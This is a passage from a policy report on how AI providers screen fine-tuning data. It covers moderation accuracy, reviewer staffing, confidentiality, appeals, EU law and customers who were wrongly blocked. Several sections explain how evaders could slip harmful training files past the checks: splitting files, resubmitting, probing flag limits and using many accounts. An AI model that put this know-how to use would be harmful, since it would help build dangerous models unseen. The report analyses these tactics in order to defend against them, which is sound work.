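The published comparisons favour AI, but by very different margins. In early tests described by Meta (2026), one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another recognised an account takeover from three signs that would each look harmless to a reviewer: a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. By November the advantage was smaller. Dupré (2026) quotes a company statement that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. The sexual solicitation result was probably one of the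 best cases. Meta's statement gives no underlying error rates, but if people get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, a system that makes 13% fewer mistakes still gets about 9 wrong.

Employees gave the Guardian a less favourable account of the change, which Dupré summarises. They said the AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up. Some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users had more trouble getting mistakes fixed. These complaints don't necessarily contradict Meta's averages, because a system can do better on routine posts and worse on unusual ones.

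The evidence gives a provider good reason to have AI read every file first, but much less reason to rely on AI alone for unusual cases, such as a clinic's transcripts or a safety team's dangerous questions.

### How many reviewers a provider would need

Providers do not publish how many jobs they receive each month, so this calculation is only illustrative. Suppose the 10,000 jobs in the earlier auditing agent example arrive in one month. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent flags about six harmful jobs and 100 acceptable ones. Reviewing all 106 at two hours each takes 212 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 160 hours a month, so the provider needs about 1.3 reviewers.

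At an assumed $100 an hour, this adds about $2 to the cost of each of the 10,000 jobs, which have an average price of $120. Facebook would have needed 750,000 people to spend two hours on every item its reviewers handled in 2020. A provider can therefore probably afford to review whole jobs in more depth than any platform can afford to review posts.

The table shows that the result depends on the assumptions. The 5.4% false positive rate is the upper end of the statistical range for that agent, and 820 jobs a day is the rough figure for OpenAI's early service.

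| Assumptions | Flagged jobs a month | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As above | 106 | 212 | 1.3 |
| 820 jobs a day | 260 | 520 | 3.3 |
| Eight hours per flagged job | 106 | 848 | 5.3 |
| 5.4% false positive rate | 545 | 1,090 | 6.8 |
| 5.4% false positive rate and eight hours per flagged job | 545 | 4,360 | 27 |

In the last row, review would cost about $44 per job, more than a third of the price. That would be hard to justify for six harmful jobs a month, unless some of them were very dangerous.

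Two hours is also too short to read a large file. At 30 seconds per example, a reviewer could read 240 examples and would have no time left to look at the model. A file of 100,000 examples would take 833 hours. Two hours is enough only if software chooses what the reviewer reads, and the reviewer will probably miss any problem in the examples it doesn't select.

If reviewers misjudge one flagged job in ten, the provider will refuse about ten acceptable jobs and five harmful ones. Requiring a second reviewer to agree before each refusal would take about 30 more hours, and the provider would then refuse about one acceptable job and between four and five harmful ones. This assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, but in the Oversight Board's case both reviewers got the same post wrong.

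### Why confidentiality is the main obstacle

A customer may have promised its patients, clients or business partners that no outsider will read the material in its training file, and its contract with the provider may forbid the provider's staff to inspect the file.

Some customers will give up a service to keep their data private. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their conversations with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, so that it could detect misuse spread over many requests. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

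Anthropic had limited human access to the data. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log recorded every review, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). These controls help against careless or curious staff, but they don't help a customer who has promised that nobody outside the company will see the data. In August, Anthropic said it would move to a system in which customers keep the 30 days of data on their own servers or with a cloud provider.

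Microsoft relies on software, not human readers, to check fine-tuning. The software runs in the customer's private workspace, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict. An employee who wanted to check a disputed verdict would have no flagged example or model answer to look at, so they would have to run the evaluation again or ask the customer for evidence.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI has designed a system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for misuse across many requests without showing the content to its staff. It extends Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep an approved customer's prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced the system in August. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of the rollout to 22 September and supplies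 the storage details in step 2.

1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safety software checks that exchange by itself.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer. It writes them to cloud storage that the customer controls, where they stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy.
3. Software examines related exchanges together. It might find somebody who keeps probing the safeguards, coordinates several accounts or disguises a threat as routine research.
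4. If the software identifies a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the activity, but its staff don't see the content. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to share some of them to explain legitimate work or to appeal.

In another version, the encrypted content stays on OpenAI's servers and the customer controls the keys. As an exception in both versions, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and has people review them, because the law requires it to report such material.

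The privacy promise covers OpenAI's employees rather than its software, which has to decrypt the content to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objected in August that neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper and an implementation guide, which answer part of the objection but are the company's own descriptions of its system rather than an independent audit.

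Training files don't get this protection. OpenAI currently lists uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for both Zero Data Retention and the version of Private Safety Processing that stores content at OpenAI. It keeps them until the customer deletes them. A hospital could therefore have stronger protection for its conversations with a model than for the records it used to train one.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, since OpenAI can't train on a file it doesn't hold. But a provider could still divide information the way the system does. Software would read the whole file, the provider's staff would see only a category and a severity, and the customer would see the lines that led to that rating.

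### Ways to limit what a reviewer reads

Automated review exposes the least customer data to people. In a job advertisement for a privacy researcher, OpenAI describes minimising human review as part of a long-term goal. But staff who see only a category and a severity can't tell whether the software was right. In the staffing calculation, about 95% of flagged jobs are acceptable, so a flag alone is a reason to ask the customer questions, but not to accuse them.

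A reviewer can check redacted excerpts. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects and masks personal information in text. A customer could run it on its own computers and send the provider only the masked lines. This would protect many of the patients in a clinic's file, though an unusual medical history can identify someone without a name. It would do little for a chemical company, because masking names leaves a secret process readable. Excerpts also can't show a pattern that depends on the whole file. They are most useful when the flags concern particular lines, as with the Azure customer whose job failed because of 70 violent lines.

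A reviewer can read unmasked text if the customer consents. The provider should choose which lines to read, because a customer with something to hide would pick harmless ones. Some honest customers will have to refuse. A law firm, for example, may have no right to share its clients' secrets. Refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. The provider should respond first by testing the trained model more thoroughly, which doesn't require anyone to read the file.

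A customer who mainly worries that the provider will learn its secrets may accept an independent reviewer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement that could be adapted for this. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and disputes. These organisations assess OpenAI rather than its customers' files, but a doctor or lawyer bound by professional secrecy could read a file under similar conditions. This would be slow and expensive, and one more outsider would see the data, so it makes sense only for a few serious cases.

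A provider may also need to read some data without consent when the possible harm is severe. OpenAI reserves this power for conversations. If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can withdraw the usual privacy controls from a specific customer for certain models, then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI gives the customer written notice in advance, which is fair to an honest business but gives a malicious one time to stop. A training file is easier to investigate in this respect, because the provider already holds it when the flag appears. The contract should state what kind of flag allows a person to open the file and how many people may see it.

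### Which decisions need a person

A person should decide whether to close an account, accuse a customer of deliberate misuse or report a customer to the authorities, because these actions are hard to undo. Software can still act immediately to limit harm, for instance by holding an upload that matches a known abuse image.

A person should also make the decision if the customer's line of work might explain the flags, or if the data and the finished model give conflicting evidence. Software can accept jobs that no check has flagged. It can also withhold a model that clearly fails a safety test, as OpenAI's and Microsoft's systems do, as long as the customer can ask a person to review the result.

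The reviewer needs to see the data, the model's behaviour and the customer's stated purpose. The data should include the flagged examples with their prompts, a random sample of the others and a note of who or what wrote the answers. To judge the behaviour, the reviewer needs the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same questions. If a filter stopped the job before training, the provider can train the model privately and test it. At the average price of $120, this costs little more than paying the reviewer for an hour. The statement of purpose should say who will use the model and for what.

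Any one of these can mislead a reviewer. A reviewer who saw only the answers could not have distinguished the two files of insecure code that Betley and colleagues tested. A reviewer who knew that the customer studied proteins would probably have cleared the protein model that the auditing agent wrongly scored as risky.

A customer can easily invent a purpose, however. Somebody who wants a model that writes malware can claim to teach a security course. The reviewer should check whether the examples make sense for such a course, and whether the model also helps with attacks that no course would include. If the model's behaviour contradicts the customer's explanation, the reviewer should give more weight to the behaviour. The reviewer should also record the examples and answers behind the decision, so that someone else can check it if the customer disputes it.

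## What should happen when a legitimate customer is blocked?

A reviewer's notes help a blocked customer only if the customer can get the decision reviewed again. Posts on OpenAI's and Microsoft's support forums describe businesses and researchers who couldn't, and who often never learned what was wrong. These anecdotes show how vetting can go wrong for an honest customer, but not how often it does, because people write them when something has failed. Nobody outside the companies has checked the files. The dated posts are from 2024 and 2025, and both companies may have changed their checks since.

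### What blocked customers describe

An academic who studies political discourse started the OpenAI thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* after OpenAI refused a training file for GPT-4o mini. The examples contained some crude language and political debate, and the same task had run on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support team suggested using the public moderation tool to find the problem examples, then changing or removing them. Removing them would have made the new results impossible to compare with those from GPT-3.5. The academic then tried SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of tweets, and got the same error. One customer in the thread had asked OpenAI to exempt a dataset and had received no acknowledgement almost three weeks later.

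Other customers in the thread had followed the support team's advice without success. One ran 900 examples through the public tool and removed the 17 it flagged, but OpenAI still refused the file. Another found that no example scored above 0.12 in any category. A third trained on some examples the public tool had flagged, so passing the tool was neither sufficient nor necessary for acceptance. When the customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asked for an explanation, the only reply came from another customer with the same problem.

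Several customers resorted to splitting their files and uploading each piece separately, and some pieces passed. A limit on the total number of flags per file would produce this result. Under a five-flag limit, a file with eight flags fails, but two halves with four flags each both pass. A customer could search for the offending line this way and never find one.

OpenAI refused some customers' data even though it had accepted the same data in another job. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer ran two jobs at the same time on data that differed only in whether the instructions to the model were labeled "system" or "developer". One job finished and the other failed the data check. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a dataset worked for training GPT-3.5 but failed the check for every newer model the customer tried.

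In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Lin (2025) asked whether the threshold for detecting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, had changed that month. A Microsoft moderator, apparently also guessing, answered that OpenAI had "likely" tightened its rules.

The test of the finished model can also change without notice. In October 2025, the customer who started the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* retrained a model on an old dataset with the same settings and random seed. The earlier model had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but the new one failed. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, and advised customers to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. Nothing had been wrong with the customer's data, so editing it would not have fixed the problem.

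Microsoft's customers were at least told which category their data had triggered. Cohen (2024) reports in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that Azure rejected a file for violence without identifying the lines responsible, even though the file had already been filtered with OpenAI's public moderation tool. Part of the data was dialogue from films and television. Ayala asked whether the organisation's permission to change its content filters could also cover the check on training data, but nobody posted an answer.

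Telling customers which category their data was flagged under doesn't help much if the category makes no sense for that data. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 reports that OpenAI failed a $500 job for "harassment", although the data taught a specialised programming language. OpenAI's support chatbot later said that the failed job had cost nothing. Several of the customer's earlier jobs had also been wrongly flagged, but the customer hadn't pursued them because each cost only about $5, so a provider that counted complaints would have missed them.

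### What European law requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online intermediaries, gives users of social platforms three ways to deal with a decision like these. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' material must explain itself when it removes material, or suspends a service or account, because of what the user supplied. The text published by the Council of the EU specifies what the explanation must contain:

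- the facts behind the decision
- the law or contract term that the company relied on, and why the material breaks it
- whether software detected the material or made the decision
- how the user can challenge the decision

The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible, and the user must get it by the time the restriction takes effect.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so software can't settle complaints alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the ruling. Small companies are exempt from both articles.

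OpenAI's refusal message would probably fall short of Article 17. It lists two possible grounds joined by "or", so a customer can't tell which one applied and can't argue against it. Microsoft's message comes closer to meeting the requirement because it includes the category.

### Does a fine-tuning service count as hosting?

No court or regulator seems to have decided whether Article 17 covers fine-tuning. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. Its introductory text gives cloud computing and file storage as examples, but whether a particular service counts as hosting depends on what it technically does.

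A training file fits the definition fairly well, since the customer uploads it and the provider stores it. Training fits less well, because it turns the stored examples into something new. The Act can apply to one part of a service and not another, so it might cover the stored file but not the training. Even if it covers the file, refusing a training job might not count as restricting the service under Article 17. Articles 20 and 21 are less likely to apply, because they bind only hosts that make users' material available to the public, and a training file stays private.

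Most of the legal debate so far concerns chatbots. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build. Legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) is more doubtful that generative AI fits the Act's categories. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the status of the chat function remains open. The designation brings extra duties from January 2027 but does not settle any question about fine-tuning.

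The companies' own filings differ in which services they cover. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and its search function, custom GPTs, the video generator Sora and the developer forum, where customers complain about blocked files, but not the fine-tuning service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of the Claude.ai website and app. Microsoft's *Report Summaries* lists a report for Azure as a whole, which may or may not include the check on training data.

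A provider could meet Article 17's standard without waiting for a ruling. The classifier has already produced a category and a score for every line, so writing a better message would take very little work.

### What happens when people appeal

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. The table shows the main European figures alongside Anthropic's figures for banned accounts, which come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The first row comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The next two come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which totals figures from the reports of the largest platforms and search engines. The figures for Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies that settle disputes under Article 21, come from its *Transparency Report April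 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

| Type of challenge | Period | Cases | Decided against the company |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Internal complaints | Two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal complaints, largest services | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Out-of-court disputes, largest services | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
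| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals against account bans, Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 11% |

The two rates for Appeals Centre Europe differ so much because of default decisions. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user without seeing it. The centre made 7,378 such decisions, 72% of the total. These decisions show that platforms often failed to supply the content, but not whether the platforms' original decisions were right.

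Much of the problem involves account suspensions. More than 5,000 disputes over suspensions were eligible, but the centre received the content it needed to rule in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those, a lower rate than for any other type of dispute. It overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions it could review on removed posts, which are the closest equivalent to a refused training file.

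A user can win a dispute without getting the platform to change its decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that cases against TikTok at User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, ended as the body had recommended almost 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. But more than a third of the cases User Rights completed didn't need a ruling, because the platform reversed its decision after receiving the user's explanation. At one platform this happened in over half of cases, and at another in about 2%.

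A provider should begin an appeal by asking the customer what the data is for. It should also keep the flagged lines and the model's answers until the appeal period ends.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to an error rate that platforms calculate for themselves. It can still be very different from the actual error rate, because few people appeal and those who do are unrepresentative. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* database held about 3.65 billion explanations of platform decisions from the previous six months. The largest services handled about 63 million complaints in the second half of 2025, including those at Google Search, which did not disclose the outcomes. Users apparently challenge fewer than 2% of decisions, though the periods and companies behind the two figures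 don't match exactly.

The share of appeals that succeed can change with who appeals, even if the share of blocks that are wrong stays the same. Suppose a provider blocks 1,000 jobs, 200 of them (20%) wrongly, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. If half of the 200 wrongly blocked customers appeal, along with one in 20 of the other 800, the provider gets 140 appeals and reverses 100 of them, or 71%. If appealing is tedious, and only a tenth of the wrongly blocked customers appeal while a fifth of the others do, the provider gets 180 appeals and reverses 20, or 11%.

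This probably explains some of the differences between platforms. TikTok reversed 46% of complaints and YouTube less than 10%. YouTube also suspended users about 1.5 million times in that half-year for repeatedly making unfounded complaints, which suggests that it receives many weak ones. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%. Some of its sellers may have supplied a missing document or corrected a listing, in which case SHEIN's original decision could have been right at the time.

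The number of reversals gives a lower bound on mistaken bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, so if those reversals were correct, at least 0.4% of the bans were mistaken. The true share could be far higher, since only 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal. But many of the accounts that didn't appeal may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead.

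A provider can estimate the share of refusals that were mistaken by having reviewers examine a random sample of refused jobs, whether or not the customers appealed. The reviewers would also find customers like thomas11, who ignored several false flags because each was too minor to argue about.

### Refusing a file without punishing the customer

A false accusation can do much more damage than a refused file. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. The father took them, and his phone automatically copied them to Google's cloud. Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account two days after he took the pictures, and it also reported him.

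The father lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and phone number, which was also with Google. Police obtained the contents of his account and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator couldn't tell him by phone or email because neither worked any more. Google refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared him.

The photographs were new, so a classifier must have flagged them. Google says trained staff check such flags before it makes a report. But a reviewer who sees only the picture doesn't know that a nurse asked for it. A paediatric clinic that wanted to train a model on its patients' photographs could have the same problem with many more images.

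Google made several decisions that called for different amounts of evidence. Stopping the upload protected against a serious harm and would have done little damage to an innocent user. The law required Google to report the image if it appeared to be abuse material. Permanently closing the account deprived the father of things unrelated to the photographs, and refusing to reconsider after the police had finished their investigation did nothing more to protect children.

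A fine-tuning provider should also treat refusing a file and suspending an account as separate decisions. When it refuses a file, the customer's existing models should keep running, and the customer should still be able to use other services and download stored data. The provider should suspend the account only if it has evidence of misconduct by the customer, such as a false statement of purpose or repeated attempts to disguise the same harmful examples.

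Some companies already do part of this. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes how, in its consumer services, software records each account's violations and sends warnings. Repeated misuse can lead to the loss of one service or the whole account, and a person reviews appeals against closed accounts. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, people whose individual accounts are banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data.

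Automatically recording every refused training file as a violation would be risky. A customer who splits a refused file into 20 pieces to find the problem could collect several refusals in an afternoon and look like a persistent offender. A refusal should count against the account only after a person has confirmed it.

Account closures also need outside scrutiny, which has been slow to arrive even on platforms. Meta's Oversight Board had been working for about five years before it agreed, in the second half of 2025, to examine how Meta disables accounts (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

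### Exemptions for approved uses

Some customers will be blocked repeatedly because a screening classifier's errors cluster on certain kinds of text. An appeal can clear one file, but a company that trains a violence classifier every month needs lasting approval. Microsoft already reviews requests for this kind of approval for the filters on deployed models, and could do the same for training data.

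Meta's cross-check programme shows how exemptions can go wrong. It covered a list of users that included politicians, celebrities and business partners. When Meta's systems flagged a listed user's post for breaking the rules, the post stayed up while staff reviewed it further, whereas most users' posts came down straight away. In December 2022 the Oversight Board concluded that Meta had structured the programme mainly to serve its business interests, although Meta had described it as a way to protect important speech.

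The Board also found that reviews took more than five days on average, during which harmful posts could spread. Meta had never measured whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate. The Board recommended that Meta set public criteria for inclusion, treat people listed for their commercial value separately, and hide posts with severe violations during the review.

Fine-tuning providers face an even stronger temptation to favour large customers, because their customers pay them directly. When thomas11 asked OpenAI to exempt a model from the check, thomas11 cited about $35,000 of spending over the past year. The better argument was that the data contained only programming examples, and that argument would have been just as strong from a student who had spent $5.

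An exemption should therefore depend on the work the customer is doing. A hospital and a two-person start-up that train crisis-line models should fill in the same form and meet the same criteria. Each exemption should name the category, the purpose and an end date. It should never cover verified matches with illegal images, and the finished model should still have to pass a safety test suited to its purpose. The provider should publish how many exemptions it grants and for what purposes. It should also compare the results for exempt and ordinary customers, which Meta failed to do.

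An exemption can be a higher limit on flags. The clinic's clean files of 1,000 examples get about 20 flags on average, so a limit of 33 would stop only about 0.5% of them if the count varies by chance alone. But ten harmful examples would add only about eight flags and would usually get through. The higher limit should therefore apply only to text that depicts or discusses self-harm, and the ordinary limit should still apply to answers that encourage it.

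### How much to explain

Providers have a reason to keep refusals vague, since anything that helps an honest customer fix a file may also help a dishonest one disguise it. The size of this risk depends on what the provider reveals. There seem to be no published measurements of it for training files, but the earlier five-flag rule for files of 1,000 examples allows a rough comparison.

Telling a blocked customer which category triggered the refusal does very little to help an evader. Someone who put bomb-making instructions in a file already knows why the provider refused it. For an honest customer, the category may be the most useful fact, because it shows whether the data was misclassified and whether an exemption might apply.

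Naming every flagged line is riskier. If the classifier flags eight of the ten harmful examples, a complete list also reveals the two it missed, and the evader can write more like them. A short sample reveals much less, because a line missing from it may still have been flagged. An honest customer can often see from three lines that the classifier is flagging film dialogue. Microsoft's error message has room for such a sample, but the messages that Cohen and Ayala quoted didn't include one.

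Of the details a provider could reveal, the limit helps an evader most. The five-flag rule catches nearly all files with ten harmful examples but only about 17% of files with three. An evader who knows the limit can include only three, though that may be too few to change the model much. Most honest customers gain less from knowing the limit. A clinic, for example, can't get below five flags without discarding data it needs.

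| What the provider reveals | Use to an honest customer | Use to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Shows what kind of material caused the refusal | Very little |
| A few flagged lines | Shows whether the classifier misread the data, and gives the customer something to dispute | Some examples that the check catches |
| All flagged lines | Allows the customer to correct or replace each one | Also reveals which harmful examples the check missed |
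| Limit on flags | Shows how many lines to replace | Shows how many harmful examples will probably get through |

Refusing to explain a block doesn't stop evaders from learning what triggered it, because they can keep submitting files to see which ones pass. If one flag were enough to refuse a file, anyone could find a single flagged line among 1,000 by halving the file and resubmitting about ten times. Honest customers would have to do the same work to find the problem, and they would have less patience for it.

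The more capable evaders don't need explanations, because their files might never be refused. OpenAI's public tool didn't flag most of the attacks that Egler and colleagues tested. Vague refusal messages mainly affect people whose data looks bad, many of whom are innocent.

A sensible default is to name the category and identify a few of the flagged lines in every refusal, but keep the limit private. For crude language or depictions of violence, the provider can identify all the flagged lines, because a mistake there does little harm. For answers that enable serious harm, it can identify all of them only after a reviewer has looked at the job and found the customer's purpose credible.

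### An appeal procedure

Hearing appeals would be cheap. In the earlier staffing example, reviewers refused about 15 of 10,000 jobs. If all 15 customers appealed and each appeal took two hours at $100 an hour, the cost would average 30 cents per job over all 10,000 jobs. If software alone made the refusals, and its errors clustered as in the clinic example, it would refuse about 125 jobs, and appeals would cost $2.50 per job, about 2% of the average price. A provider could handle appeals as follows.

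1. Give a reason with the refusal. The message should identify the rule, the category and a few of the lines, and state whether a person took part in the decision. It should also make clear whether the data check refused the file, the finished model failed a test, or the service broke down, as it did in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*.

2. Set a deadline for both sides. The customer could have six months to appeal, as under the Digital Services Act. The provider could run a second, more accurate classifier within a day and give a person's decision within five working days. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which would be too slow for most businesses. A customer whose file OpenAI refuses this month would get the answer after the company had stopped accepting jobs. If the provider misses its deadline, it should train the model and test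 it, but not release it automatically.

3. Use a fresh reviewer. Somebody who took no part in the refusal should read the customer's explanation before looking at the first reviewer's conclusion. If the first reviewer judged only the data, the second should also test the model.

4. Record the outcome and its cause. The classifier may have misread the lines. It may have read them correctly, while the rule was wrong to refuse that kind of customer. Or the customer may have replaced some examples, in which case the refusal may have been right. Counting all of these as one reversal rate would hide what needs fixing. The record should include the version of the classifier, so that staff can see whether appeals rose after an update.

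5. Correct the system, then look for other customers with the same problem. Misread lines should go into the classifier's test set and, after a second person has checked them, into its training data. A wrong rule needs a new limit or an exemption, since retraining the classifier wouldn't help. The provider should then rerun similar refused jobs itself and tell those customers the result. After the October 2025 fault, OpenAI's customers had to find the forum thread and try again. Before releasing a new version of the classifier, the provider should also run it on files that it has already accepted, with the customers' permission. If the new version would refuse one of them, a person should look at the file before the customer next tries to use it.

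## How do evaders adapt, and what slows them?

A refused customer who doesn't appeal can change the file and submit it again. Many do this to correct an honest mistake or get past a faulty check, but an evader wants to train the same harmful model on a file that looks harmless. Platforms have faced evaders for as long as they have removed posts.

### Coded words and returning accounts

When a platform blocks a word, people often switch to a variant that their readers still understand. Instagram restricted searches for hashtags that promoted eating disorders. A 2016 study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues examined 2.5 million related posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that variants of the restricted tags became more complex over time. The communities that used the variants showed 15% to 30% more participation and support. The restrictions may not have caused that increase, because the most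 committed users may have been the most likely to adopt the variants. But a fixed list of words becomes less useful as people adapt to it.

A moderation classifier becomes outdated in a similar way and needs new labelled examples. Unlike a platform, a fine-tuning provider can also test the finished model, whose answers may reveal what the wording of the file concealed.

People also come back after a ban. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the removal of about 9,000 accounts, pages and other assets that belonged to a single terrorist organisation trying to re-establish itself.

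### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 before Facebook removed it, but by then someone had copied it.

*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) explains that Facebook took a digital fingerprint of the original video so that its systems could remove similar videos automatically. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload and roughly 300,000 after people had posted them. The upload check therefore missed about one in five of the copies Facebook found, and the true miss rate would be higher if other copies went undetected.

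The main difficulty was that the copies differed. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) reports that Facebook blocked over 800 visually distinct variants of the video. One group worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many others altered the video without meaning to, for instance by filming a television screen. Facebook also began matching soundtracks, which caught some copies whose pictures had changed too much to match visually.

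Facebook shared the variants through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, so that other companies could look for them. Each variant had nearly 1,900 copies on average, so adding one fingerprint to the database could stop many uploads. Later that year, the forum's members adopted a joint procedure for attacks of this kind.

Fine-tuning providers could share fingerprints of training files that reviewers have confirmed as attempts to build a harmful model. How much this would help depends on how often the same files turn up at different companies, and nobody seems to have published figures on that. A shared list would also spread mistakes, because a customer whose file was wrongly listed by one provider would have trouble at all of them. Safety researchers use some of the same public datasets as attackers, so a match should lead to a review, not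 an automatic refusal.

### Learning from refusals

An evader can learn from refusals that give no reasons, as in the earlier example of halving a file to find a flagged line. But each accept-or-reject answer can at best halve the number of rules that fit what the evader has seen, so three answers would still leave 128 of 1,024 possible rules.

Evaders who keep trying can also succeed by luck alone. The table shows the chance that at least one version of a harmful file gets through the check, assuming each version's result is independent of the others.

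| Versions submitted | Check catches 90% of harmful files | Check catches 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

Versions of the same file resemble each other, so a check that refuses one will often refuse the next, and repeated attempts will succeed by chance less often than the table suggests. But evaders also learn between attempts, which makes success more likely. A provider that knows only its recall per file could badly overestimate the share of evaders it stops.

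Providers can slow evaders with little effort by making their decisions consistent. Some of OpenAI's customers found that the service accepted data in one job and refused it in another, which rewards resubmitting refused data. A provider can compare each new file with the customer's earlier ones, keep the flags on unchanged lines and score only the new lines. Evaders then can't clear flagged lines by resubmitting them, but honest customers who replace those lines can still get their file accepted. Flags should also add up across jobs that use parts of the same file or continue training the same model.

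The provider can then limit each customer to, for example, three refused versions a week before a person has to review the case. Jobs that pass shouldn't count towards the limit, because customers often train on the same data several times to compare settings.

### Accounts that cost nothing

If each account is limited to three attempts, someone with 20 accounts gets 60. Facebook's experience shows how hard it is to control accounts that anyone can create for free. According to Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a report on the company's work in Europe, Facebook took action against 692 million fake accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Meta estimated that fake accounts still made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth.

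The number of fake accounts Facebook removes depends heavily on how many accounts people try to create. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that quarterly removals ranged from 1.4 billion in late 2024 to 687 million two quarters later. Annual totals have varied even more. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* puts them at 6.5 billion in 2021 and 2.62 billion in 2023. A rise could mean that Facebook got better at finding fake accounts, or only that someone automated the creation of more.

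Meta also told the committee that its systems found 99.9% of the fake accounts in the fourth quarter before any user reported them. Like Google's figure for blocked advertisements, this leaves out whatever the company never found. The estimated share of fakes among active users is more informative, and it rose slightly even as removals grew by more than half. That share would presumably be much higher if Facebook stopped removing fake accounts, so the company has to keep removing them.

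AI providers' ban counts are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and nearly eight times as many in the following six months. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

Linking accounts, as Facebook does with coordinated networks, lets a company remove everything an evader controls at once. Meta told the committee that it took down six such networks in the first half of 2026, totaling about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 pages and 704 Instagram accounts. Those numbers are tiny compared with a billion automated removals, but each case required an investigation.

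### Checking who the customer is

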